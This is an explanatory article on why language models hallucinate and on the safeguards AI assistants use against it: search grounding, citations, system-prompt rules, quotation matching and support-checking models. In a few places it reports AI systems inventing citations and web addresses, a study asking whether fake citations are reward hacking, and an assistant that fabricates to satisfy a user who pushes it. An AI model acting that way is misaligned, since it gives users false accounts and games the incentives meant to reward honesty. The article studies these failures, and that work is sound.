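# Hallucination safeguards in AI assistants, and whether models can anticipate their own fabrications

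## What is a hallucination, and why do language models produce them?

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from May 2025 in which three popular chatbots were asked for the title of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of them searched the web. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, at MIT in 2007. Kalai's actual dissertation, finished at Carnegie Mellon in 2001, is titled "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning".

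An invented dissertation title does little harm, but the same kind of error has done more in law and journalism. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports more than 220 US federal cases involving AI hallucinations in the first quarter of 2026, including one in which the court ordered an attorney to pay the other side over $55,000. In May 2026 *The New York Times* corrected an article that had printed an AI-generated summary of a Canadian politician's views as a direct quotation, a case the programmer Simon Willison blogged about.

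Companies that make AI assistants try to guard against hallucinations by attaching links to sources, training models to decline some questions, running automatic checks and displaying warnings. How well these safeguards can work depends partly on what causes the errors and partly on whether a model has any usable information about which of its answers are wrong.

### How a model produces text

A language model is a program that computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far. To generate text, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model until its predictions fit an enormous body of existing text, which yields a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant, largely by rewarding the responses that human raters or automatic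 graders prefer.

The basic process of generating text has no step that checks whether a sentence is true. The model produces a remembered date and a made-up one in the same way, and both read equally well. Pretraining offers little help because the text isn't labeled true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. The model has to approximate the whole distribution of language from examples of fluent text.

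### Wrong by the document, wrong about the world

Whether an output counts as a hallucination depends on what one checks it against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers adopted the term and also checked outputs against the supplied document. If an article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations, and a model's summary says it exceeded them, the article alone shows that the summary is wrong. Later work widened the term to include errors about the world. Asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, a model that names Haruki Murakami is wrong because Jon Fosse won, even though the model had no document to work from.

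An answer can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is then asked for his address. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address, which is true of the world but contradicts the passage. The opposite happened in December 2024, when the AI summary above Google's search results gave a release date for *Encanto 2*, a film that did not exist. The summary had repeated, more or less faithfully, what it found on a fan fiction wiki.

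The technical terms for hallucinations are easy to misread because papers define them differently. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making*, a review of how people and models work together, uses "factuality" for errors about the world and "faithfulness" for departures from the instructions or the supplied text. It then divides unfaithful output into "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the supplied text, and "extrinsic" ones, which that text can neither confirm nor refute. Kalai and colleagues instead define an extrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the training data or external reality. A claim that a method cuts extrinsic hallucinations by 40% therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

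Ordinary usage has loosened as well. Mike Caulfield, who writes on digital literacy, complained in September 2025 that "hallucination" once meant things made up out of nothing and that people now apply it to any error or imperfect summary. Willison, who quoted the complaint, had noticed the same drift. The complaint is fair, and using the narrower word "fabrication" for a hallucination that invents a specific item, such as a court case, a quotation or a web address, addresses most of it. The three dissertation titles were fabrications. The false *Encanto 2* date was made up on the wiki and the model only repeated it, so the model did not fabricate it. The distinction matters because a reader can often expose a fabricated case by searching for it and finding nothing, but must read a real case to discover that a summary distorts it.

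### Why pretraining produces errors on rare facts

Kalai and three co-authors (Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech) explain hallucination in two parts, one for each stage of training. They made this argument in the 2025 paper and published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026.

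The part about pretraining starts from an easier task than writing. Imagine a program that only has to sort statements into valid and erroneous, on a test where half the items are true statements from the training text and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can do this job: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off, and otherwise reject it. The cut-off is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible erroneous statements. Writing |V| for the number of valid ones, the authors prove that

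error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof treats the sorter's two kinds of mistake separately. If the sorter wrongly accepts an erroneous statement, the model by definition generates that statement with a probability above the cut-off, 1/|E|. The statement's weight in the sorting test is only half of 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the sorting error rate. For valid statements that the sorter wrongly rejects, the proof uses δ, the gap between how much probability the model and the training text each put above the cut-off. If δ is small, the model must also put about as much probability below the cut-off as the training text does. When valid statements are few, they can't absorb much of that probability, so the rest goes to errors.

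For birthdays the correction terms nearly vanish, because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. No pattern connects a name with a date, so when a birthday is absent from the training text, the sorter can do little better than guess and is wrong about half the time. Doubling that rate gives a lower bound of nearly one on the language model's error rate for such birthdays. OpenAI compares this to labelling pet photographs by the pet's birthday. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no amount of training will let it work out a pet's birthday from a photograph.

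The paper estimates how common such facts are with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations that have appeared exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. National capitals appear over and over, and models rarely get them wrong. This all assumes error-free training text, and the falsehoods in real text should lead to more hallucinations.

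The account fits the opening example less well than one might expect. Academic works tend to appear many times, on personal pages, in reading lists and in other people's references, so few of them should be one-off facts. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this in the *Nature* paper and suggest another cause, that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. They put letter-counting errors in the same class. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" because it receives the word in chunks rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word before answering, reliably gives the correct answer, 1.

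Two other papers examine the storage problem in more detail. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treat memorizing facts that follow no pattern as deciding whether a claim is on a list of true ones. They prove that when memory is limited, the most efficient strategy gives high confidence to some claims that are not on the list, even with perfect data and optimal training. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) distinguishes errors about facts missing from the training text from errors about facts that were in the text but that the model stored too coarsely. Its claim is deliberately narrow, and compression is one of several mechanisms. Coarse storage seems the better explanation for garbled references, though neither paper settles the question.

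### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training should remove many of these errors, and to some extent it does. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that it doesn't remove more because most tests of language models reward guessing. These tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". On such a test, a guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining (declining to answer or admitting ignorance) earns nothing. Of ten influential benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave some, but might still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors. Developers use these scores to choose data, methods and finished models, so their choices favor guessing even if nobody intends it.

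OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model has slightly higher accuracy, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

The remedy that the authors propose is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Choose a threshold t, the confidence above which an answer is worth having. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t). A model whose chance of being right is p then scores, on average,

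p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

and this is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). Answering at 60% confidence scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80% it scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, and the model should answer.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
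| 0 (t = 0) | +0.60 | +0.80 | +0.95 |
| 1 (t = 0.5) | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 3 (t = 0.75) | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 9 (t = 0.9) | −3.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

The top row is the ordinary test, where it is always worth answering. Even a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer reverses the SimpleQA ranking, with o4-mini falling to −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini to −4.

A February 2026 test of this used four models that were then at or near the frontier: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. On the ordinary test, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its score with a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.28. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty.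 Without the safeguard, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough, and all four scored worse at penalties of 3 and 9 than a program that always abstains.

### What critics dispute

Accuracy scoring favours guessing as a matter of arithmetic, but it is much less certain that this is what makes real models fabricate. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions from law, science and medicine to open models saved at successive stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but lowered it in the three base models first tested. This is roughly what one would expect if training had rewarded answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting any data, that post-training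 would raise fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, and that prediction failed. The other results could have a different explanation, since a model trained to follow instructions will supply a citation when a user asks for one. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", and settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

The proposed remedy has also worked poorly, at least on small models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested stated scoring rules on twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention but instead reduced it by less than one percentage point. Abstention therefore depended on the wording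 and hardly at all on the threshold. Moon points out that to follow a threshold, a model needs permission to abstain, a usable estimate of its probability of being right, and the ability to compare that estimate with the threshold. When Moon supplied the probability in a separate test, the models still barely responded to the threshold. The frontier models in the *Nature* paper did respond, so scale may be part of the explanation. Moon's results also don't rule out better behaviour from models trained and selected on such tests. They do show that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is taking its probability of being right into account.

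Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some baseline rate, which scoring incentives then increase. OpenAI says hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues give a simple proof: a program that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. They argue that errors are inevitable only for base models whose probabilities match the training text.

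Much of the disagreement is resolved by asking whether the system has to answer. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, separates the two cases. Classical results from the 1930s imply that a program forced to answer yes or no to every question in a rich enough formal language must get some wrong. A program that may abstain can avoid all error by never answering, so what matters is how much it can safely answer. For a standard formal theory of arithmetic, no program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every statement the theory proves and "no" to every statement it refutes, even if it may abstain on all others. A program that always finishes and never errs must therefore abstain on some questions that the theory settles. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) draws on a related theorem by Bastounis and colleagues, which says that a system that always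 answers and treats every paraphrase of a question alike will go wrong infinitely often on certain problems, some of them in basic arithmetic. Here too, the system can avoid these errors if it is allowed to say "I don't know".

OpenAI has the stronger argument, but it settles less than it might seem to. The theorems are worst-case results about formal questions, and they don't give an error rate for an assistant. Whether a particular court case exists, for example, is a decidable question. Guo and Li describe a harder obstacle to abstaining, though under idealized conditions. If limited memory leaves a model as confident in some falsehoods as in the facts it has stored, permission to abstain will not help, because the model's confidence does not distinguish the answers it should withhold.

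### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two separate measures of how good a model's confidence is. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

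A model's confidence can be well calibrated without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model gives every answer 70% confidence and 70% of its answers are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Confidence can also distinguish right answers from wrong ones while being poorly calibrated. If a model gives every right answer 99% confidence and every wrong answer 98%, its confidence separates them perfectly, but it is far too high for the wrong ones.

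Under the scoring rule, better discrimination can raise a model's score even when its accuracy and calibration stay the same. On a hundred questions with t = 0.75, the "70%" model's confidence never reaches the threshold, so it abstains throughout and scores 0. If it answered everything, it would score 70 − 30 × 3 = −20. Suppose a second model would also get 70 of the hundred right, but is 95% confident on sixty questions, with 57 of those right, and 32.5% confident on the other forty, with 13 right. It is just as well calibrated, but it answers the sixty, abstains on the forty and scores 57 − 3 × 3 = 48.

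A model can have a low calibration error and still hallucinate often. Kalai and colleagues point out in the *Nature* paper that a model could answer every question wrongly, attach 0% confidence each time, and be perfectly calibrated. Pretraining tends to produce a kind of calibration, because a model whose probabilities are systematically too high or too low can improve its predictions by rescaling them, and base models are often well calibrated. Post-training can disrupt this. An assistant that has learned to abstain well no longer reproduces the probabilities of its training text, and Kalai and colleagues think it shouldn't.

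## What safeguards do assistant products build in, and how do they work?

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant where Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was born. The answer is Petoskey, Michigan, though Shannon grew up in nearby Gaylord. An assistant could guess the wrong town from memory, name the right town but cite a biography that doesn't exist, or find a real biography and mistake Gaylord for the birthplace. These errors need different safeguards. Some control what text the model is given before it answers, while others attach sources as it writes or check the finished answer.

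### Web search

Grounding means giving a model documents and having it answer from them. The documents most often come from a web search. *Web search tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build products on its Claude models, uses a question about Claude Shannon's birth as its example. The model first writes a search query. Separate software runs the search and adds the results, including Wikipedia's article on Shannon, to the text the model is continuing. The model then answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan.

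Once the search adds "Petoskey" to the text so far, the model is much more likely to name the right town than it would be from its training alone, though the model itself has not changed. Search helps most with facts that are rare in the training text or too recent to be in it.

According to Google Cloud's *Web search*, written for customers who use Claude through Google, the model decides when to search. A model that is confident in a false memory may therefore never look it up. Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, an unofficial copy of Anthropic's instructions from mid-2026, includes a rule against this, requiring Claude to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, however confident it is. The copy is weak evidence of the exact wording, and even as copied, the rule would not cover the Shannon question, which is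 not about the present day.

The search may also return something false, as Google's did with the *Encanto 2* release date. Developers can list either the only sites the search may use or the sites it must avoid, though according to Google Cloud's instructions they can't use both lists at once. Blocking works only if the developer thinks of the bad site in advance. An approved list avoids this problem but excludes every good site that nobody thought to include.

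### Closed collections

Some products take the approved list further and let the assistant draw only on vetted documents. CNN's Stelter, in *This chatbot wants to solve AI’s news problem*, described one of them, NewsGuard AI, at its launch in June 2026. NewsGuard rates the reliability of news outlets, and its chatbot uses only the outlets it rates reliable and thousands of other vetted sources, such as government websites. The chatbot can also consult NewsGuard's catalog of more than 64,000 debunked claims. Answers carry prominent links, often to half a dozen news outlets. The service costs $6 a month, and half the revenue goes to publishers according to how often the chatbot cites them.

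The main benefit is that a site outside the collection can't mislead the assistant. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, presents this as a defense against foreign disinformation, and he considers the leading AI models alarmingly susceptible to it. It should work just as well against misleading content from fan wikis.

But NewsGuard vets outlets rather than individual articles, and a reliable outlet can still publish an unreliable article. For example, any assistant that relied on *The New York Times* could have repeated its false quotation from the Canadian politician before the newspaper corrected it. NewsGuard AI also reads only what publishers make freely available, so it can't use a paywalled article even if it is the best source on the subject.

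Google's NotebookLM leaves users to vet the sources, since they supply the documents they want to ask about. If a user asked where Shannon was born, it would probably answer correctly from an uploaded biography, but it should give no answer if the user had uploaded only Shannon's technical papers, which don't mention his birthplace.

Whether an assistant abstains in such a case depends on the model. The assistant can't retrieve anything outside a closed collection, but the model still has what it learned in training and can add remembered or invented details to what it reads. Anthropic's current guide for developers, *Reduce hallucinations*, suggests explicitly telling Claude to use only the supplied documents and not its general knowledge, but the software can't enforce that instruction.

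### Written instructions

Makers also give such requests to their own assistants. At the start of each conversation, the software inserts a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the user normally doesn't see. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024, and the first ones were dated July 12, 2024 (Willison, 2024).

Anthropic's *System Prompts* preserves the July 2024 instructions for Claude Opus 3, which told the model to end some answers with a short reminder that it might hallucinate. The rule applied to answers with a lot of precise information about a very obscure subject, the kind "unlikely to be found more than once or twice on the internet". Anthropic aimed the warning well, because Kalai and colleagues later linked errors in base models to nearly the same category, one-off facts. But the rule was difficult to follow, because the model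 had to estimate how often a fact appears on the internet without searching it.

Anthropic's 2024 instructions for another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also had a rule about sources. Whenever Claude cited a particular article, paper or book, it had to tell the user that it had no access to search or a database, that it might hallucinate citations, and that the user should double-check them. By February 2025, under the instructions for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model was to share what it knew about niche topics without naming particular works. This was meant to keep invented titles out of answers, since users could still copy them despite a warning.

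The instructions for Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, contain none of these rules, but a missing rule is poor evidence about how often a model hallucinates, because Anthropic could have removed it for several reasons. The model may no longer have needed it. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggested reading a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do before its makers told it not to, and on that reading a deleted rule is a solved problem. The wording may also have become outdated, since the old rules had Claude deny having access to search, which would be false in an app that offers it. Anthropic has also come to prefer short prompts. In 2026 it cut 80% of the prompt for its programming tool Claude Code, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes a staff member who said that the newest models work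 better with fewer rules and examples.

Under Anthropic's published instructions for Claude Opus 5, dated November 9, 2026, Claude should say when it is not certain that something it recalls is true and relevant, and suggest that the user turn on web search. The instructions appear in English on an otherwise Indonesian page, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). For over-the-counter children's medicine, Claude should search for the product's label and confirm it against an official copy. If it can't search or can't find the label, it must not give a dose from memory, and should refer the person to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian page with another model's instructions from June, has the rule about uncertainty but not the one about medicine.

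The medicine rule is stronger than the general rule because it applies whether or not Claude is confident. The general rule can't catch the confident falsehoods that Guo and Li describe. Anthropic can't extend the medicine rule's approach to everything, since an assistant that refused to recall any fact without searching would be slow and often useless offline.

These published instructions are also incomplete. Anthropic explains in *System prompts*, the current index page, that it publishes one version per model, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that chats with search turned on use other versions. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 about the gap. The model replied that rules for web search and citations are in separate blocks, which the software adds according to the features in use. A model's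 account of its own instructions may be a hallucination, but this one agrees with Anthropic's explanation. Outsiders therefore can't read the official rules for what Claude should cite when it has search results.

*Reduce hallucinations* suggests several instructions for developers who build products on Claude. The simplest is to give Claude explicit permission to say "I don't know", which Anthropic says can drastically reduce false information. Moon's results suggest some caution, because a model can abstain often without weighing how likely it is to be right. Users can also undo the effect. Slack warns that if its assistant, Slackbot, says it doesn't know and the user asks it to try again without adding anything new, it is likely to hallucinate to produce a satisfying answer.

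For documents longer than about 20,000 tokens, Anthropic recommends having Claude first copy out the relevant passages word for word. In the company's example, Claude reviews a privacy policy by extracting the passages relevant to data protection law, then analyzing only those. If it finds none, it writes "No relevant quotes found". This puts the evidence directly before the answer instead of somewhere in dozens of pages, and gives the model a natural point to stop if it finds none. But the model generates quotations token by token like any other text, so it can alter them, and it can also miss relevant passages.

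### Linked sources

A model that cites a source without searching writes the web address in the same way. It would probably get the address of Shannon's Wikipedia article right, because that address is common in training text and consists of the site's name followed by Shannon's. For an obscure paper, the model can imitate the form of a publisher's addresses but produce one that doesn't work, much as the three chatbots produced plausible titles for Kalai's dissertation.

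When an assistant searches the web, the address it cites can come from the search engine. In Anthropic's example, the search results include the address of the Wikipedia article, and the citation for the sentence about Petoskey uses the same address. According to the 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Web search tool*, each citation contains the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. Anthropic requires developers to show these citations as visible, clickable links. The model did not make up the cited page, though the page may later change or disappear.

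In January 2025, Anthropic launched a similar feature, Citations, for documents that developers supply themselves. The Decoder's *Anthropic adds source citations to Claude models* reports that developers previously had to write complicated prompts to get basic source information from Claude, and the results were inconsistent. The information company Thomson Reuters had built its own system for its legal assistant, CoCounsel, and found it hard to maintain.

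*Citations*, Anthropic's current documentation, demonstrates the feature on a two-sentence document: "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The user asks what color the grass and sky are.

Software splits the document into sentences, the smallest pieces Claude can cite, and passes them to Claude with the question. As Claude writes its answer, it adds pointers in a standard format to the sentence or run of sentences that supports each claim. Software then converts the pointers into quotations and positions. For example, if the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", the claim that the grass is green is linked to the first sentence, at characters 0 to 20, and the claim that the sky is blue to the second, at characters 20 to 36. For a PDF, the position is a page number. The developer's product can display the citations as numbered notes, links or highlighted passages.

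The conversion makes a fabricated quotation impossible, because the software copies the text from the document and Claude never has to reproduce it. Claude can't invent a document either. Anthropic's *Citations* (2024), a page of worked examples that the company has since updated, states that the feature will not return citations to documents or locations that the developer did not provide. But the software doesn't check whether the quotation supports the claim. If Claude wrote that the grass is blue and pointed to the first sentence, the false claim would appear beside an accurate quotation that contradicts it. A reader could easily spot the error, but only by comparing the two.

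Real answers are less tidy than the grass and sky example. Anthropic gives another example of a help desk for an invented pet shop, PetWorld. A customer who has just paid asks where to find the tracking number. Claude replies that an email with the number will arrive once the order ships, and that the customer should contact support if nothing comes within 48 hours of the order confirmation. Claude links this passage to two sentences from the shop's help pages. It then adds, without a link, that the order probably hasn't shipped yet.

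The unlinked sentence is a sensible inference from the help page and the customer's message. Claude couldn't link it to a source because no single sentence in the documents states it. But an invented store policy could also appear without a link and in the same confident tone. Readers therefore can't treat a missing link as proof of error, or assume that links elsewhere in an answer support the unlinked parts.

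Splitting a document into sentences can also strip them of context. When Willison tried the feature on a review of AI in 2024, Claude wrote that the "GPT-4 barrier" had been completely broken, with 18 organizations now having models that ranked higher than the original GPT-4. The attached passage includes the number 18, but it opens by saying that "this" has changed completely, so a reader has to go back to the document to find out what "this" refers to. Developers can preserve the context by choosing larger pieces, but readers then have to search for the relevant line. When Anthropic made each PetWorld help article a single piece, for example, the feature quoted the whole article.

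Anthropic offers two results to show how much Citations helps, but neither measures whether the answers are true. Its launch announcement (Anthropic, 2025) reported that the feature outperformed most systems developers had built themselves, raising recall by up to 15%. Recall here presumably means the share of appropriate citations that the model supplies. Endex, which makes an AI agent for financial firms, said that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" had fallen from 10% to 0% and that references per response had risen by 20%. The drop to zero is believable because the feature's design rules out invented sources. But Endex counted formatting problems in the same figure, so it doesn't show how common invented sources had been. A real source may also fail to support the claim beside it.

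The feature also has practical gaps. Claude can't cite images, so a scanned PDF without extractable text can't be a source. If a developer tells Claude to reply only in a data format such as JSON, the answer may have few or no citations. Anthropic doesn't guarantee a citation for every value Claude extracts from a document, even when the developer asks for one, and advises using software to check that each value has a source. The web search tool in Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running Claude on longer tasks, doesn't provide citations, according to the company's current search guide.

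Anthropic's *Search results* explains how developers can also pass Claude documents from a private database so that it cites them as it cites web pages, without special prompting. Each citation shows the title and source that the developer entered, so if the developer has labeled an outdated manual as the current one, the citation will too.

### Matching quotations

After the assistant writes an answer, ordinary software can check some parts of it. Direct quotations are the easiest to check, because a program can search the source document for the quoted words. Anthropic's older guide *Minimizing hallucinations* recommends this for products in which Claude writes out its own quotations. If this check had been run against a record of what the Canadian politician had said, it would have found no match for the words in *The New York Times*.

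Genuine quotations can fail an exact-match check. Claude may add "[sic]" after a spelling mistake in the document, or insert names to make a sentence clear, as in Anthropic's example "he [Brian] asked her [Diana] to dinner". It may also silently correct a mistake, such as the misspelling of "revenue" as "revene" in one of the guide's sample quotations. Anthropic therefore suggests measuring how much of the quotation overlaps with the document, or telling Claude to add nothing.

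Measuring overlap has a worse flaw than strictness, because it can accept a quotation that reverses the original meaning. In the sentence about Brian and Diana, five of the seven quoted words are in the original, an overlap of 71%. Suppose a leaflet contains the sentence "The drug is not safe for children" and the model quotes it as "The drug is safe for children". Every quoted word is in the original, so the overlap is 100%. A program that required 90% would reject the harmless clarification and accept the dangerous misquotation. An exact match would catch the missing "not", but it would accept the shorter quotation "safe for children", since those words appear in the leaflet in that order. No form of matching can establish whether a quotation keeps its original meaning.

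### Checking links and names

Slack uses a similar check for things that a quotation can't cover. Slackbot answers questions about a company's own messages and files, and its answers can include links and the names of channels and colleagues. When Slack detects a link to a file or message that doesn't exist in the company's workspace, or a reference to a person or channel that doesn't exist, it replaces it with the tag "Link not found", "User not found" or "Channel not found". Slack advises users who see one of these tags to review the whole response carefully, which makes sense because a model that has invented a channel may also have invented what people said there.

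This works well because the workspace is a complete list of what exists, so a channel that isn't in it isn't real. The open web has no such list. A program can try to open an address, but a failure may mean only that the page has moved or that the site blocks automated visits. Court cases fall in between, because a case missing from a database is suspicious only if the database should contain it.

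A successful lookup proves even less. Slackbot could link to a real message but misreport it, or attribute someone's decision to the wrong colleague, and neither error would trigger a tag. Slack's rule of thumb for the remaining errors is that anything unfamiliar is likely to be a hallucination, since Slackbot only has information the user can access. This seems too strong, because most people in a large company can access many channels they never read, and a large part of Slackbot's purpose is to find true information there that is new to them.

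Slack also suggests asking the same question again in a new chat to see if the answers agree, and Anthropic recommends a similar comparison to developers. This needs no source document, so it is useful for answers the model gives from memory. It catches guesses that vary, such as a different birthplace each time, but a model that has learned the wrong birthplace may well repeat it every time.

### Checking whether the source supports the claim

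None of these checks would catch the Gaylord error. Suppose an assistant says Shannon was born in Gaylord, links to a real biography and correctly quotes the words "Gaylord, Michigan". The link opens and the quotation matches. Finding the error requires reading the passage and recognizing that it gives Gaylord as the town where Shannon grew up.

Makers can give this task to a second model. Software splits the answer into separate claims, so "born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan" becomes one claim about the date and one about the place. It pairs each claim with the passage the answer cites for it. The second model, often a small one trained on labeled pairs of passages and claims, then estimates the probability that the passage supports the claim. If the probability is below a cut-off, the product can delete the claim, mark it as doubtful or send the answer back for rewriting. This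 check would also catch the summary that misreported a company's revenue.

A low cut-off lets weakly supported claims through, while a high one removes claims that are true and useful. The result also depends on how good the checker is and what text the developer gives it. For example, the help page alone doesn't support Claude's remark that the PetWorld order probably hadn't shipped. A checker given only that page should flag the remark, while one also given the customer's message should probably accept it.

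*Reduce hallucinations* includes a version of this check that needs only one model. In Anthropic's example, Claude drafts a press release from product briefs, then searches the briefs for a direct quotation to support each claim. If it finds none, it replaces the claim with empty brackets so that an editor can see where something is missing. A developer could add exact matching to confirm that each quotation appears in the briefs, which would leave the model to judge only whether the quotation supports the claim.

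That judgment is a self-check, so the model may misread a passage the second time for the same reason as the first. Using a different model makes the check at least somewhat independent, though two models trained on much the same text can share a misreading. Both methods also check only whether the answer matches the passage, not whether the passage is true. The invented release date for *Encanto 2* would pass either one, because the fan wiki did give that date.

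The table lists the safeguards in the order they act and describes what each is designed to do. How often linked sources actually support the claims beside them has to be measured.

| Safeguard | Error caught | Error missed |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Wrong guesses about rare or recent facts | False statements on the pages found; false memories that the model doesn't look up |
| Closed collection | Claims from unreliable sites | Mistakes in vetted documents; details that the model adds from memory |
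| Instruction to admit ignorance | Guesses in which the model has low confidence | Errors in which it has high confidence |
| Instruction to quote first | Answers that drift away from a long document | Altered quotations; relevant passages that the model overlooks |
| Linked sources | Invented documents and addresses; with Citations, invented quotations | Real passages that don't support the claim; claims without a link |
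| Exact matching of quotations | Invented or altered quotations | Accurate quotations that mislead out of context |
| Link and name checks | Links, people and channels that don't exist | Real ones that the answer misreports |
| Comparison of repeated answers | Guesses that vary from one attempt to the next | Errors that the model repeats every time |
| Support-checking model | Claims that the cited passage contradicts or doesn't mention | False claims that the passage itself makes; the checker's own misreadings |

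## Do linked sources support what the answer says?

*Understanding Fable’s Hallucination Mitigation Techniques* (Bacsich, 2026) lists four levels of failure for a linked source: an invented web address, false bibliographic details, a quotation that is not on the page, and a paraphrase that matches nothing on the page. Claude Fable 5, the model Bacsich was talking to, replied that each level is harder to detect mechanically than the one before.

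Suppose, for example, that a user asks whether walking helps with back pain, and the assistant cites a clinical trial in which people who walked every day had less pain after six weeks, but the benefit had disappeared by six months.

If the assistant invents the address, the user clicks and gets an error page. If the address is right but the assistant names the wrong journal and year, the link opens a page about walking and back pain, and the user has to compare the details to notice the error. If the details are right but the assistant invents a quotation, such as "walking halved participants' pain", the user has to search the page for those words. If the assistant instead writes that the trial found lasting relief, the user can't check the claim by searching for a phrase. The page is real and on the right subject, and the six-week result seems to support the claim, so the user will find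 the error only by reading as far as the six-month result.

The list ranks failures by how hard they are to detect, not by how much harm they do. A wrong year misleads hardly anyone, but a patient might act on the promise of lasting relief.

### Invented addresses

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,000 web addresses cited by ten OpenAI, Google and Anthropic AI systems, most of them from 2025. A program tried to open each address and looked up any that failed in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had existed but since gone offline; otherwise, the address had probably never existed.

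By this method, between 3% and 13% of each system's addresses were invented, and between 5% and 18% failed to open for either reason. Both rates were highest for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in deep research mode, where an assistant searches many pages and writes a long report. It cited 113 addresses per question, so an average report contained about 15 invented ones. OpenAI's deep research mode invented only 3.5% of its addresses.

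Some products apparently invented addresses instead of copying them from their search results. For four OpenAI models with web search, including GPT-4.1, the archive had no copy of any address that failed. If these models had been copying from search results, some of the failures should have been real pages that had since disappeared. Rao and colleagues draw the same inference but could not inspect the products to confirm it. The samples were also small, since GPT-4.1's 5.4% was 18 out of 336 addresses.

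The archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never saved would be counted as fabricated. This error raises the paper's estimates, even though the paper describes them as conservative lower bounds.

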